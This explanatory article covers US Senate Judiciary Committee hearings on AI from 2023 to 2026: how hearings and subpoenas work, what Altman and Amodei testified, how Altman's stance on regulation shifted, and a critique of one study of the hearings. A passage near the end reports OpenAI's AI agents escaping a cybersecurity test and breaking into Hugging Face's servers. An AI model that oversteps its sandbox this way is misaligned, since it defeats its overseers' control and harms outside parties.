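# The Senate Judiciary hearings on AI harms and the questioning of AI executives

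## How a Senate Judiciary hearing works, and which ones dealt with AI

The Senate Committee on the Judiciary is a standing committee with 22 members (twelve Republicans and ten Democrats in the Congress of 2025–26). It handles bills on the courts, criminal law, copyright, competition and the right to sue, and it vets the president's judicial nominees. Since May 2023 the committee and its subcommittees have held a series of hearings on artificial intelligence. Company executives dominated the early hearings, while later witnesses were mostly bereaved parents, former employees, artists and researchers.

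A hearing is a public session where a committee takes testimony from witnesses and questions them. Hearings do not make law. Most of the AI hearings took place in subcommittees, which are smaller groups of the committee's members, each with its own chair.

### From the invitation to the printed record

The chair picks the subject and the date. Staff then look for witnesses and often interview them in advance. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committees generally try for a range of views but may invite witnesses who hold only one. The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of its committee members ask. It seldom invokes this right formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. A one-sided panel therefore breaks no rule, which matters when judging the evidence.

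The committee invites witnesses by letter, and they can decline. In May 2026 Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the full committee, invited the heads of Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to a June hearing on child safety. None had yet agreed to come, according to Roll Call's *Social media CEOs called to Senate Judiciary hearing* (2026). The committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

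The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025–26 require at least seven days' public notice of a hearing, unless the chair and the ranking member (the minority's lead senator) agree there is good cause for less. Witnesses must file a written statement and a CV at least 24 hours before the hearing, or 48 hours if the committee gave two weeks' notice. The chair can bar a witness who files late from giving an opening statement or from testifying at all.

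On 16 September 2025, for example, the Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism met in Room 226 of the Dirksen building to hear about chatbots and children. Its chair, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened the session at 2.47 p.m., according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Seven senators attended, six of them from the eleven-member subcommittee. The seventh, Peter Welch of Vermont, sat only on the full committee, whose rules let any member join a subcommittee hearing but not vote there. The rules require only one senator to be present for sworn testimony.

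Hawley and the ranking member, Richard Durbin of Illinois, made opening statements. Three parents, an officer of the child-safety group Common Sense Media and a psychologist from the American Psychological Association then took the oath as witnesses. Hawley told them that the Judiciary Committee and all its subcommittees swear in their witnesses. Most Senate committees rarely do so at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion guide to testimony. A witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury.

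Each witness had five minutes to speak, then each senator had seven minutes to ask questions. Senate rules do not limit questioning time, so each committee sets its own limit. Committees also set the order of questioning, usually alternating between the parties by seniority or going by order of arrival. In practice, the process is looser. Durbin came late from a vote. Hawley did not notice that Welch had arrived and skipped him, then apologised. Welch, who had not heard the testimony, used the time to thank the parents and asked no questions.

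A senator's seven minutes have to cover their own remarks and perhaps four or five witnesses, which leaves little time to press anyone on a vague answer. Senators can partly make up for this by sending witnesses written questions after the hearing, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers. Hawley adjourned the hearing at 4.29 p.m. and kept the record open for 14 days.

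The result is a very large document. The spoken part, an hour and 42 minutes, takes up 30 pages. The prepared statements with their attachments run from page 31 to page 628. The answers to written questions fill the next 68 pages, and half of those belong to one witness, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media. The contents list ends at page 697, where the items that others submitted for the record begin. Someone who watched the video and stopped there has missed most of the evidence. The wait is long, too. A library catalogue entry for the Senate Judiciary Committee volume describes a copy that the cataloguer viewed online on 26 January 2026, more than four months after the session. (A transcript or recording has to go online sooner, within 21 business days.)

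### What a hearing can and cannot do

According to the Congressional Research Service, questioning lets senators clarify testimony, build a public record and gather information for later action. Committees also use hearings to get publicity. The service's guide to arranging witnesses notes that they may include celebrities to draw press coverage.

Public hearings let anyone check what an executive promised, which outsiders cannot do after a closed meeting. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the Senate's discussion of AI in closed meetings. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wrote to him that June to object. They still consider the closed meetings a consequential mistake, as they explain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026).

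Unlike a trial, a hearing has no judge to rule on evidence and no opposing lawyer to cross-examine witnesses, and senators may ask leading questions. The committee cannot fine a company, award damages or order a product off the market. To change what companies must do, senators need a bill, which has to go through a different kind of meeting.

That meeting is the markup, at which the committee debates a bill, amends it and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate. The chair has the main say over which bills get a markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024). A bill can be marked up without a hearing, and most hearings don't lead to a markup. One senator can take testimony at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, but to report a bill, a majority of the committee (twelve of its 22 members) must be present, and most of those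 present must vote for it. Any member can have the bill held over for at least a week.

After a bill leaves committee, the majority leader decides whether to bring it to the floor, meaning the full Senate. A contested bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate before it can pass by a simple majority. The House must then pass the same text and the president must sign it. A unanimous committee vote doesn't guarantee any of these steps. At a full committee hearing in January 2024, Durbin, then chair, said the committee had unanimously reported five bills on online child sexual exploitation within a year (transcript from Rev, 2024). One of them, his STOP CSAM Act (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), had not become law when that Congress ended a year later.

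Three legal terms come up at nearly every one of these hearings, and senators rarely pause to define them.

Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In January 2024, Durbin complained that it had let technology companies grow rich without fear of being sued over unsafe practices. Section 230 is hard to apply to chatbots because it covers information supplied by someone else, and a chatbot composes its own replies. A company that relies on it has to argue that those replies still count as another person's content.

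Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes. Applying this law to AI would mean treating a chatbot more like a car with bad brakes than like a newspaper or a bulletin board. In his opening statement on 16 September 2025, Durbin announced a bill along these lines, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court.

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Debates that sound as if they are about safety are often really about preemption, since a weak federal law that preempts can leave people with less protection than no federal law at all. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's round-up, describes the argument at a House subcommittee that September. Republican witnesses wanted preemption so that states could not stifle innovation. One of them, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market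 think tank, set out options from a general moratorium on state AI rules to a narrower ban on state rules for the most advanced models. Democrats wanted to keep state safeguards and the common law, the judge-made law under which people usually sue for injury.

### The two subcommittees

Two subcommittees held most of the relevant hearings. In 2023–24, when Democrats had the majority, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Hawley as ranking member. Cory Booker of New Jersey chaired the Subcommittee on Criminal Justice and Counterterrorism. Since Republicans took the majority in January 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has chaired Privacy, Technology, and the Law, with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota as ranking member, and Hawley has chaired the renamed Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, with Durbin as ranking member, according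 to POPVOX, a site that tracks Congress.

A subcommittee's name does not reliably indicate what its hearings cover. Hawley had worked on AI with Blumenthal for two years, and he kept holding hearings on it after moving to the crime subcommittee. In July 2025 that subcommittee took testimony on the use of copyrighted books to train AI models (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), although the committee has a separate subcommittee for intellectual property. A chair's interests seem to matter more than the formal division of labour.

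Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January 2027, so the Judiciary Committee and all its subcommittees are due to get new chairs. Some of the AI work may also leave the committee. Senate Democrats are debating how to regulate AI quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee, a body set up for a single subject, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

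### The hearings, May 2023 to late 2026

The hearings were most frequent at the start. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the session of 25 July 2023 as the committee's fifth on AI that year. The list below is a selection and is fuller for the first two years than for 2026.

| Date | Body | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Executives of OpenAI and IBM; a cognitive scientist |
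| 7 June 2023 | Intellectual Property | Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property, Part I | Patent specialists from Google and Novartis; professors |
| 13 June 2023 | Human Rights and the Law | Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights | Target of a voice-cloning scam; researchers; a civil liberties advocate |
| 12 July 2023 | Intellectual Property | Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property, Part II | Stability AI, Adobe and Universal Music; an artist; a law professor |
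| 25 July 2023 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Head of Anthropic; two computer scientists |
| 12 September 2023 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Executives of Microsoft and Nvidia; a law professor |
| 10 January 2024 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: The Future of Journalism | Publishers and broadcasters; a journalism professor |
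| 24 January 2024 | Criminal Justice and Counterterrorism | AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions | A police officer; a law professor; a government auditor |
| 16 April 2024 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of AI: Election Deepfakes | A state election official; voice-cloning and deepfake-detection firms |
| 30 April 2024 | Intellectual Property | The NO FAKES Act | A singer; entertainment companies and a union; a law professor |
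| 17 September 2024 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Former insiders of OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| 9 April 2025 | Crime and Counterterrorism | A Time for Truth (on Meta and China) | A former Facebook executive |
| 21 May 2025 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025 | A singer; the recording industry; YouTube; advocacy groups |
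| 16 July 2025 | Crime and Counterterrorism | Too Big to Prosecute? (on copyrighted works in AI training) | A novelist; professors; a lawyer |
| 16 September 2025 | Crime and Counterterrorism | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots | Three parents; a child-safety group; a psychologist |
| 22 April 2026 | Full committee | Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation | AI policy researcher Helen Toner, among others |
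| 4 August 2026 | Crime and Counterterrorism | Your Data, Their Profit: The Consumer Cost of AI Surveillance Pricing | A union lawyer; economic policy advocates; a former Visa data chief; a marketing professor |

Which hearings count as AI hearings is a matter of judgment. The list includes the April 2026 session on Chinese theft of trade secrets because senators widened it to AI, as IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026) reported. It leaves out three others that were mainly about social media or games, although they involved the same senators and many of the same arguments. Blackburn's subcommittee held two of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) had a former Meta researcher as a witness, and its *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026) covered jury verdicts against social media companies. The third was a session on the gaming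 platform Roblox on 17 November 2026, which the Senate Judiciary Committee lists on its website.

Other committees also hold AI hearings, and press reports often confuse them with the Judiciary Committee's. For example, a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held the "rogue AI" hearing of 30 September 2026, as LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

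Through September 2023, senators could question people who ran or spoke for the companies building the largest models. No head of such a company testified at the later hearings in the table. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta testified before the full committee in January 2024, but that hearing was about the sexual exploitation of children on social media.

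## What AI executives told senators, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at the first hearing in Blumenthal's series. The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law also heard from Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's methods. Thirteen senators attended, four of them from outside the subcommittee, according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The hearing lasted almost three hours.

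Blumenthal began by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Several senators then said that Congress had acted too late on social media and must not do the same with AI. Much of the questioning reflected that regret, as senators asked what rules to write and mostly treated the witnesses as advisers. Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for having already met privately with senators.

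### Altman asks for a licence

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government could require licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, then the full committee's senior Republican, made the suggestion more concrete. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether the same should apply to AI tools. Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away. Graham asked why Altman was so willing, but did not follow up when Altman answered that OpenAI had been open about the technology's downsides as well as its benefits.

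Montgomery said IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk is greatest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. When she said that existing regulators could deal with many of the issues, Graham repeatedly interrupted her and said he could not understand how anyone could think such a transformative technology needed no agency. The executive who agreed with him hardly had to explain his position. Later that morning, Montgomery told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a need for a specialised agency.

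John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman gave his fullest answer of the hearing. First, a new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. Second, models would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards. Kennedy asked him to send the details but did not question him about the proposals themselves. He asked instead whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy also asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and held no equity in OpenAI.

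Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was one of two Democrats who tested Altman's licensing proposal. She said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. When Altman brought up labels on AI-generated images, she pointed out that labels don't require a licensing scheme. He conceded the point and said licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most intellectual work, and "not for what these models are capable of today". That limit on his proposal is important for judging how far he later reversed himself.

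Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which systems a law would cover. Altman said the easiest line to draw would be the amount of computation used to train a model, but he would rather draw it by what a model can do. Ossoff asked which abilities he had in mind, and Altman offered to follow up with a thoughtful answer. Ossoff told him to try anyway, since Altman was "not making law". Altman then named the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents.

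### Where the answers got vaguer

Altman was much less specific about who should be liable when AI causes harm. Durbin asked what the history of Section 230 should teach AI companies, and Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer. Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed him, and Altman said that was beyond his legal expertise. When Graham asked again, Altman said that companies should have clear responsibility and that OpenAI wasn't claiming Section 230's protection.

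Hawley returned to liability near the end. He distrusted the idea of an agency because he thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman asked, apparently in earnest, whether people couldn't already do that. Hawley said that no federal law guaranteed people harmed by generative AI a way into court, and Altman agreed that clearer laws would be good. Hawley then turned to Marcus, who thought lawsuits would be too slow, and they argued about whether lawsuits would be slower than Congress.

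Marsha Blackburn asked Altman to commit to training no models on artists' copyrighted work without their consent. She had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and she also mentioned Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator. Altman said that Jukebox was a research release that few people used. Blackburn reminded him of Napster, the file-sharing service that cost musicians a lot of money. He said that creators should benefit from the technology and that OpenAI was still asking them how. He had neither made nor refused the commitment when her seven minutes ran out.

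Child safety, which would dominate the hearings of 2025, took up a few minutes. Ossoff asked Altman about children's use of ChatGPT. Altman said users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but people got around such limits all the time, so OpenAI tried to make the product safe for whoever used it. Ossoff warned him to get well ahead of the issue, because the subcommittee would look harshly on technology that harmed children. Altman said he couldn't agree more. He added that OpenAI didn't design its systems to maximise engagement, and that it was so short of the chips needed to run its models that it would prefer people to use the models less. No senator asked what tests OpenAI had done with children in mind. Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, which rewards companies for keeping people on screen, and Altman wouldn't rule it out.

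Altman gave his starkest answer only after another witness, Marcus, intervened. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman responded that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many different ways. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to Hawley, and nobody asked what those ways were.

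Hawley was more persistent about a pause. An open letter had called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he thought the letter's approach was wrong. What mattered, he said, was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training, and he saw nothing yet that called for a pause. Asked whether he was comfortable with everything the existing technology might do, Altman qualified his answer. He meant only that he saw no danger in training the next model, and he considered releasing one a different matter.

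### Amodei warns about biological weapons

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, testified on 25 July 2023 alongside two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Four days earlier, seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The printed record of the July session, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), shows that Blumenthal welcomed these commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

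Amodei spent most of his five minutes on the danger that AI could help people misuse biology, which Anthropic had studied with biosecurity experts for six months. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and this helps keep the public safe. Anthropic found that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated the trend and saw a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them within two to three years, which would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

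Amodei said the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the stored models themselves. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by outsiders and by national security experts in government. He also asked Congress to fund research on testing, because nobody could yet find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. He did not propose a licensing agency in his opening statement, but his tests would have worked much like a licence to release a model, since a company could not put out one that failed.

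No senator asked about the biology study in the first round of questions. Blumenthal asked all three witnesses about threats to the 2024 election, and Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams. Blackburn asked Russell, rather than the head of an AI company, whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said it was not.

Hawley asked Amodei how large a stake Google held in Anthropic. Amodei, who was under oath, guessed low double digits. When Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million and held at least a tenth of the company, Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. Hawley then asked whether there were plans to build Claude into Google's search engine, and Amodei said that wasn't occurring at present. Hawley pointed out the evasion, replying that he knew it wasn't occurring and was asking about plans. Amodei said he couldn't speak to future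 possibilities.

Blumenthal returned to the biological risk in the second round and asked whether countermeasures were within human reach. Amodei said measurement had to come first, because without a way to detect the danger any regulator would be a "rubber stamp". He was worried about doing it in time. Hawley asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. He then read from that day's *Wall Street Journal* that workers in Kenya who screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT had earned an average of between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Amodei said Anthropic's training method, in which one copy of a model helps to correct another, needed less of this labour. He believed that at least three-quarters of its contractors' workers were in the United States and Canada and that all of them earned more than California's minimum wage. Hawley said he meant to hold him to that.

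After the May hearing four senators sent Altman questions for the record. The contents list of the July volume has none for anybody.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In July Blumenthal said he wanted to move from general principles to enforceable laws. He and Hawley had already introduced a short bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which he said they had based on testimony to the subcommittee. In early September they published an outline for a much larger law, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the outline appeared the week before the 12 September hearing and was its focus.

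According to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, the framework's two main proposals were that an independent body run a licensing regime for AI and that Congress make companies legally liable for the harm their systems cause. The framework also covered national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

Less of this framework came from the executives than the timing suggests. In his opening statement in May, before any witness spoke, Blumenthal had already called for testing, disclosure, access for independent researchers, limits on the riskiest uses and liability. Liability was also Hawley's preferred remedy, and the executives had been noncommittal about it. Licensing, the most ambitious part of the framework, was different. Blumenthal's opening statement proposed neither a licence nor a new agency, but Graham,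 Marcus and OpenAI's head, Altman, all argued for both that morning. By July Blumenthal had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed a regulator, and he put licensing first on his list of emerging common ground. Hawley had said in May that agencies usually get captured, but four months later he too backed an independent licensing body.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the framework "a strong and positive step" in written testimony quoted in America's Newspapers' *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. Smith wanted licences for the companies that run the cloud infrastructure on which AI models operate, and wanted federal contractors to "self-attest" as a condition of bidding, according to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023). Self-attestation, in which a company vouches for itself, is much weaker than the outside audits Altman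 and Amodei had proposed. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers, so a licence would have put duties on it, but it could afford them more easily than a newcomer could. Marcus had raised this problem in May, warning of rules so burdensome that only the big players could comply.

William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, told senators that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction" and that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, PYMNTS reported. The second claim is hard to reconcile with earlier testimony from Nvidia's customers. In May, Altman had said the United States could set global standards partly because of the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors. In July, Amodei had said the bottlenecks were in hardware. Regulators could enforce AI rules through the hardware supply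 if Altman and Amodei were right, but if Dally was right, licensing would mostly slow down the companies that obeyed it.

The third witness at that hearing was the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. All three later answered written questions, and their answers appear in the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023). Attention was already moving to Schumer's closed forums on AI. He held the first one the day after the hearing, as Miller's *Transcript* (2023) noted on the news site Tech Policy Press.

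The framework did not become law, and Congress has not created a licensing body for AI. Hawley and Blumenthal kept working on advance testing, and their later bill on evaluating advanced models grew out of the framework.

### Altman returns, May 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before a different committee, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". Smith of Microsoft was there again, with Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript* for Tech Policy Press, all four urged a hands-off approach to AI.

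Before the executives spoke, Cruz said that the United States had prospered by regulating the early internet lightly and that Europe had fallen behind by doing the opposite. He called government guidance on best practices Orwellian and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. He promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies try out products with some of the usual rules relaxed. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, also wanted to beat China, but she thought the way to do it included technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory.

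The executives talked mainly about what the industry needed. Su called for faster progress, open ecosystems, more chip-making at home, talent, and export controls loose enough for the rest of the world to adopt American products. Smith said that the race with China would depend on whose technology other countries used most. Altman said that Cruz had inspired him to put aside his prepared remarks, and he described learning to program as a boy in an attic in St Louis during the internet boom. He also said that he didn't want to live in Europe either.

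Under questioning Altman turned down several specific proposals for regulation. His answers look like this beside those of 2023.

| Subject | Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Commerce Committee, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for AI companies | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |
| Checks before release | Models should have to pass specific safety tests, with independent audits | Requiring developers to vet systems before release would be "disastrous" |
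| Government standards | A set of safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities | On standards set by NIST: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" |
| Competition with China | One of the risks of badly designed regulation | A main theme of the hearing |

Altman did not explain in his 2025 opening statement why he had changed his mind. He came closest when he described how the world had changed. He said ChatGPT had been a curiosity in 2023, but more than 500 million people now used it every week, for purposes including medical advice and scientific work, and America's lead depended on investment in chips, energy and data centres. He also had some grounds for claiming consistency. When Peter Welch asked in 2023 what could go wrong with an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry and let China get ahead. He had also told Hirono that licences were for future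 systems.

This defence is only partly convincing. If licences were for more capable systems, the case for them should have grown stronger as OpenAI's models improved. Altman's change of position on testing is even harder to defend. In 2023 he told Kennedy that models should have to pass tests before deployment, and told the subcommittee that OpenAI had already spent more than six months on such testing for GPT-4, but two years later he opposed requiring developers to do it.

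Critics say companies welcome regulation only as long as it remains hypothetical. At the end of the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said that industries come to Congress in favour of rules, "but not those rules", and then object to all of them. He thought at the time that the AI executives were different. Rachel Leach, whose study of the hearings is discussed below, argues that executives used the promise of innovation and the rivalry with China to make strict regulation look impossible or un-American.

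Politics probably matters at least as much as either explanation. In 2023 Altman was speaking to senators of both parties who wanted to write AI rules, while the president was preparing an executive order on AI. By 2025 the chair was mocking such rules, and President Trump had made removing barriers to AI a priority. Both times Altman told the people running the hearing something close to what they had already said they believed. A senator trying to judge what a company will accept should give limited weight to a friendly answer, whether it supports or opposes regulation.

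### Did the executives shape what senators believed?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, tried to answer this from the transcripts of the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of recordings. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of text (mostly about three lines long) and grouping them under recurring ideas.

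Industry witnesses, and then senators, often said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as curing cancer, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and must stay ahead of China's. Leach calls this last idea AI nationalism. According to Leach, these beliefs led senators to play down present harms and dismiss stronger forms of regulation.

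The quotations show that executives and senators talked alike, but the study is weak evidence that senators got the ideas from executives. Its figures for industry witnesses are inconsistent. The abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the text puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen. But the appendix lists 21 people, only eight of them simply as "tech industry". It lists three more partly under industry (Marcus, Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher formerly at Google), which brings the total to eleven, a bare majority. Marcus and Bengio had come to argue for much tighter control of AI. Leach doesn't report how often each idea occurred and mentions no second coder, so there is no check on whether another reader would have sorted the passages the same way.

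The order of events is a bigger problem. Leach quotes Dally saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Booker invoking "the same metaphor", but Booker had used it in May, four months before Dally testified. Durbin's praise for AI's enormous potential, another example, comes from an opening statement he made before any witness spoke. So does Blumenthal's first mention of curing cancer, which came before Altman's. Industry may still have influenced the senators, who had met some executives in private and read the news. But similar wording in a transcript isn't enough to establish who influenced whom, especially when the senator spoke first.

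Leach's claim about inevitability is better supported. When Hawley asked about a pause in May 2023, Booker said that nobody was going to pause, and Blumenthal said that the world wouldn't wait. Neither spent long on whether the government could make companies slow down. But Leach also says this logic led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not meaningfully shape AI's development. In the hearing Leach quotes as evidence, Blumenthal proposed licences, outside audits and legal limits on some uses of AI. Some senators also questioned whether AI would benefit everyone, contrary to what Leach suggests. Hawley said in July that he was confident AI would be good for the biggest companies but much less confident about the American people. Booker pressed Altman twice about power concentrating in a few firms.

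The study also relies on a low estimate of what AI can do. Leach writes that AI models copy and do not learn, and treats the promise of general-purpose machines as hype that will never be fulfilled. But by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, and they could not have copied the proofs, because nobody had written them. The executives' grandest promises, a cure for cancer and an answer to climate change, remain unfulfilled, but senators who took large claims about AI's future seriously in 2023 were not simply being gullible.

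In the study, Leach says the hearings neglected AI's environmental harms, a criticism that holds whatever AI turns out to be able to do. In May 2023, Marcus brought up the energy needed to train large models and its effect on the climate, but no senator asked him or Altman about it.

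## When executives decline to appear: letters, document demands and subpoenas

Altman, Amodei and Smith testified voluntarily in 2023, at senators' invitation. Press reports often blur the difference between an invitation and an order. For example, Associated Press' *Tech CEOs summoned to Congress for another hearing on social media's risks* (2026) uses "summoned" for Grassley's May 2026 invitation, which the four company heads were free to refuse.

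### From a second invitation to contempt

If an executive declines an invitation, the senator can ask again, offering another date or accepting someone less senior. The next step is usually a public letter. Any senator, including one in the minority, can send one to ask questions, demand documents or tell the company not to destroy them. The company doesn't have to answer, but if the letter is part of a committee's investigation, a knowingly false answer can be a crime even when it isn't given under oath. Companies have more reason to worry about a letter from a committee chair, because a subpoena might follow.

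A senator can also settle for a private meeting. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had arranged to meet Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in his office. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the plan but would not disclose the agenda, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). An executive may well speak more freely in private than at a hearing. But a private meeting leaves no transcript, so senators cannot later hold the executive to an answer in the way Hawley promised to hold Amodei to his answer about contractors' pay.

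A subpoena is harder to get than senators' speeches suggest. Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's rules for 2025–26, only the chair of the full committee can issue one, and only with the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The chair can subpoena someone to attend a subcommittee's hearing, but the subcommittee's own chair can't. For a vote, nine members must be present, including two from the minority. If a member objects to ending debate, ending it takes twelve votes, including at least one from the minority. One party would therefore struggle to issue a subpoena alone.

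Many House chairs have more freedom to issue subpoenas and often do so without anyone else's agreement, according to *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a guide from the law firm Covington.

The Judiciary Committee can also subpoena documents or order a witness to attend a deposition, which is normally private questioning under oath. Staff from both parties can ask questions on equal terms, and the rules set no time limit. This seems better suited to a technical subject than a hearing with seven minutes per senator, though the public usually can't watch.

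Someone who defies a subpoena risks contempt of Congress, but the committee can't impose a penalty itself. In practice, the full Senate must vote either to refer the person for prosecution, with up to a year in jail on conviction, or to send its lawyers to ask a federal court to order compliance. The Senate has done both to company heads, although neither case came from the Judiciary Committee. In 2016, senators voted 96 to 0 to go to court for documents from Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified-advertising site Backpage. In 2024, they unanimously referred Ralph de la Torre, the head of the hospital company Steward Health Care, for prosecution after he failed to appear under subpoena.

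### The subpoenas of November 2023

The Judiciary Committee has shown that it can get reluctant technology executives to appear. On 20 November 2023 Durbin, then chair, and Graham, then ranking member, announced subpoenas to Jason Citron of the chat service Discord, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Linda Yaccarino of X. The three were to testify on 6 December about online child sexual exploitation, according to *Durbin, Graham Announce Subpoenas to Big Tech CEOs to Testify* (Senator Durbin's office, 2023). The committee expected Zuckerberg and TikTok's head, Shou Zi Chew, to testify without a subpoena.

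Companies normally accept a subpoena on their chief executive's behalf. Discord and X refused, so the committee had the US Marshals Service deliver the papers to Citron and Yaccarino in person. A Snap spokesperson told Axios that Spiegel had already agreed to testify and that the company was discussing dates with committee staff (*Senate Judiciary issues subpoenas to X, Snap, Discord CEOs on kids' safety*, 2023). X said it had been working in good faith and was sending the committee its updated availability that day. Discord said it had been "actively engaging" with the committee, according to CBS News' *Senate panel forced to use U.S. marshals to subpoena CEOs*.

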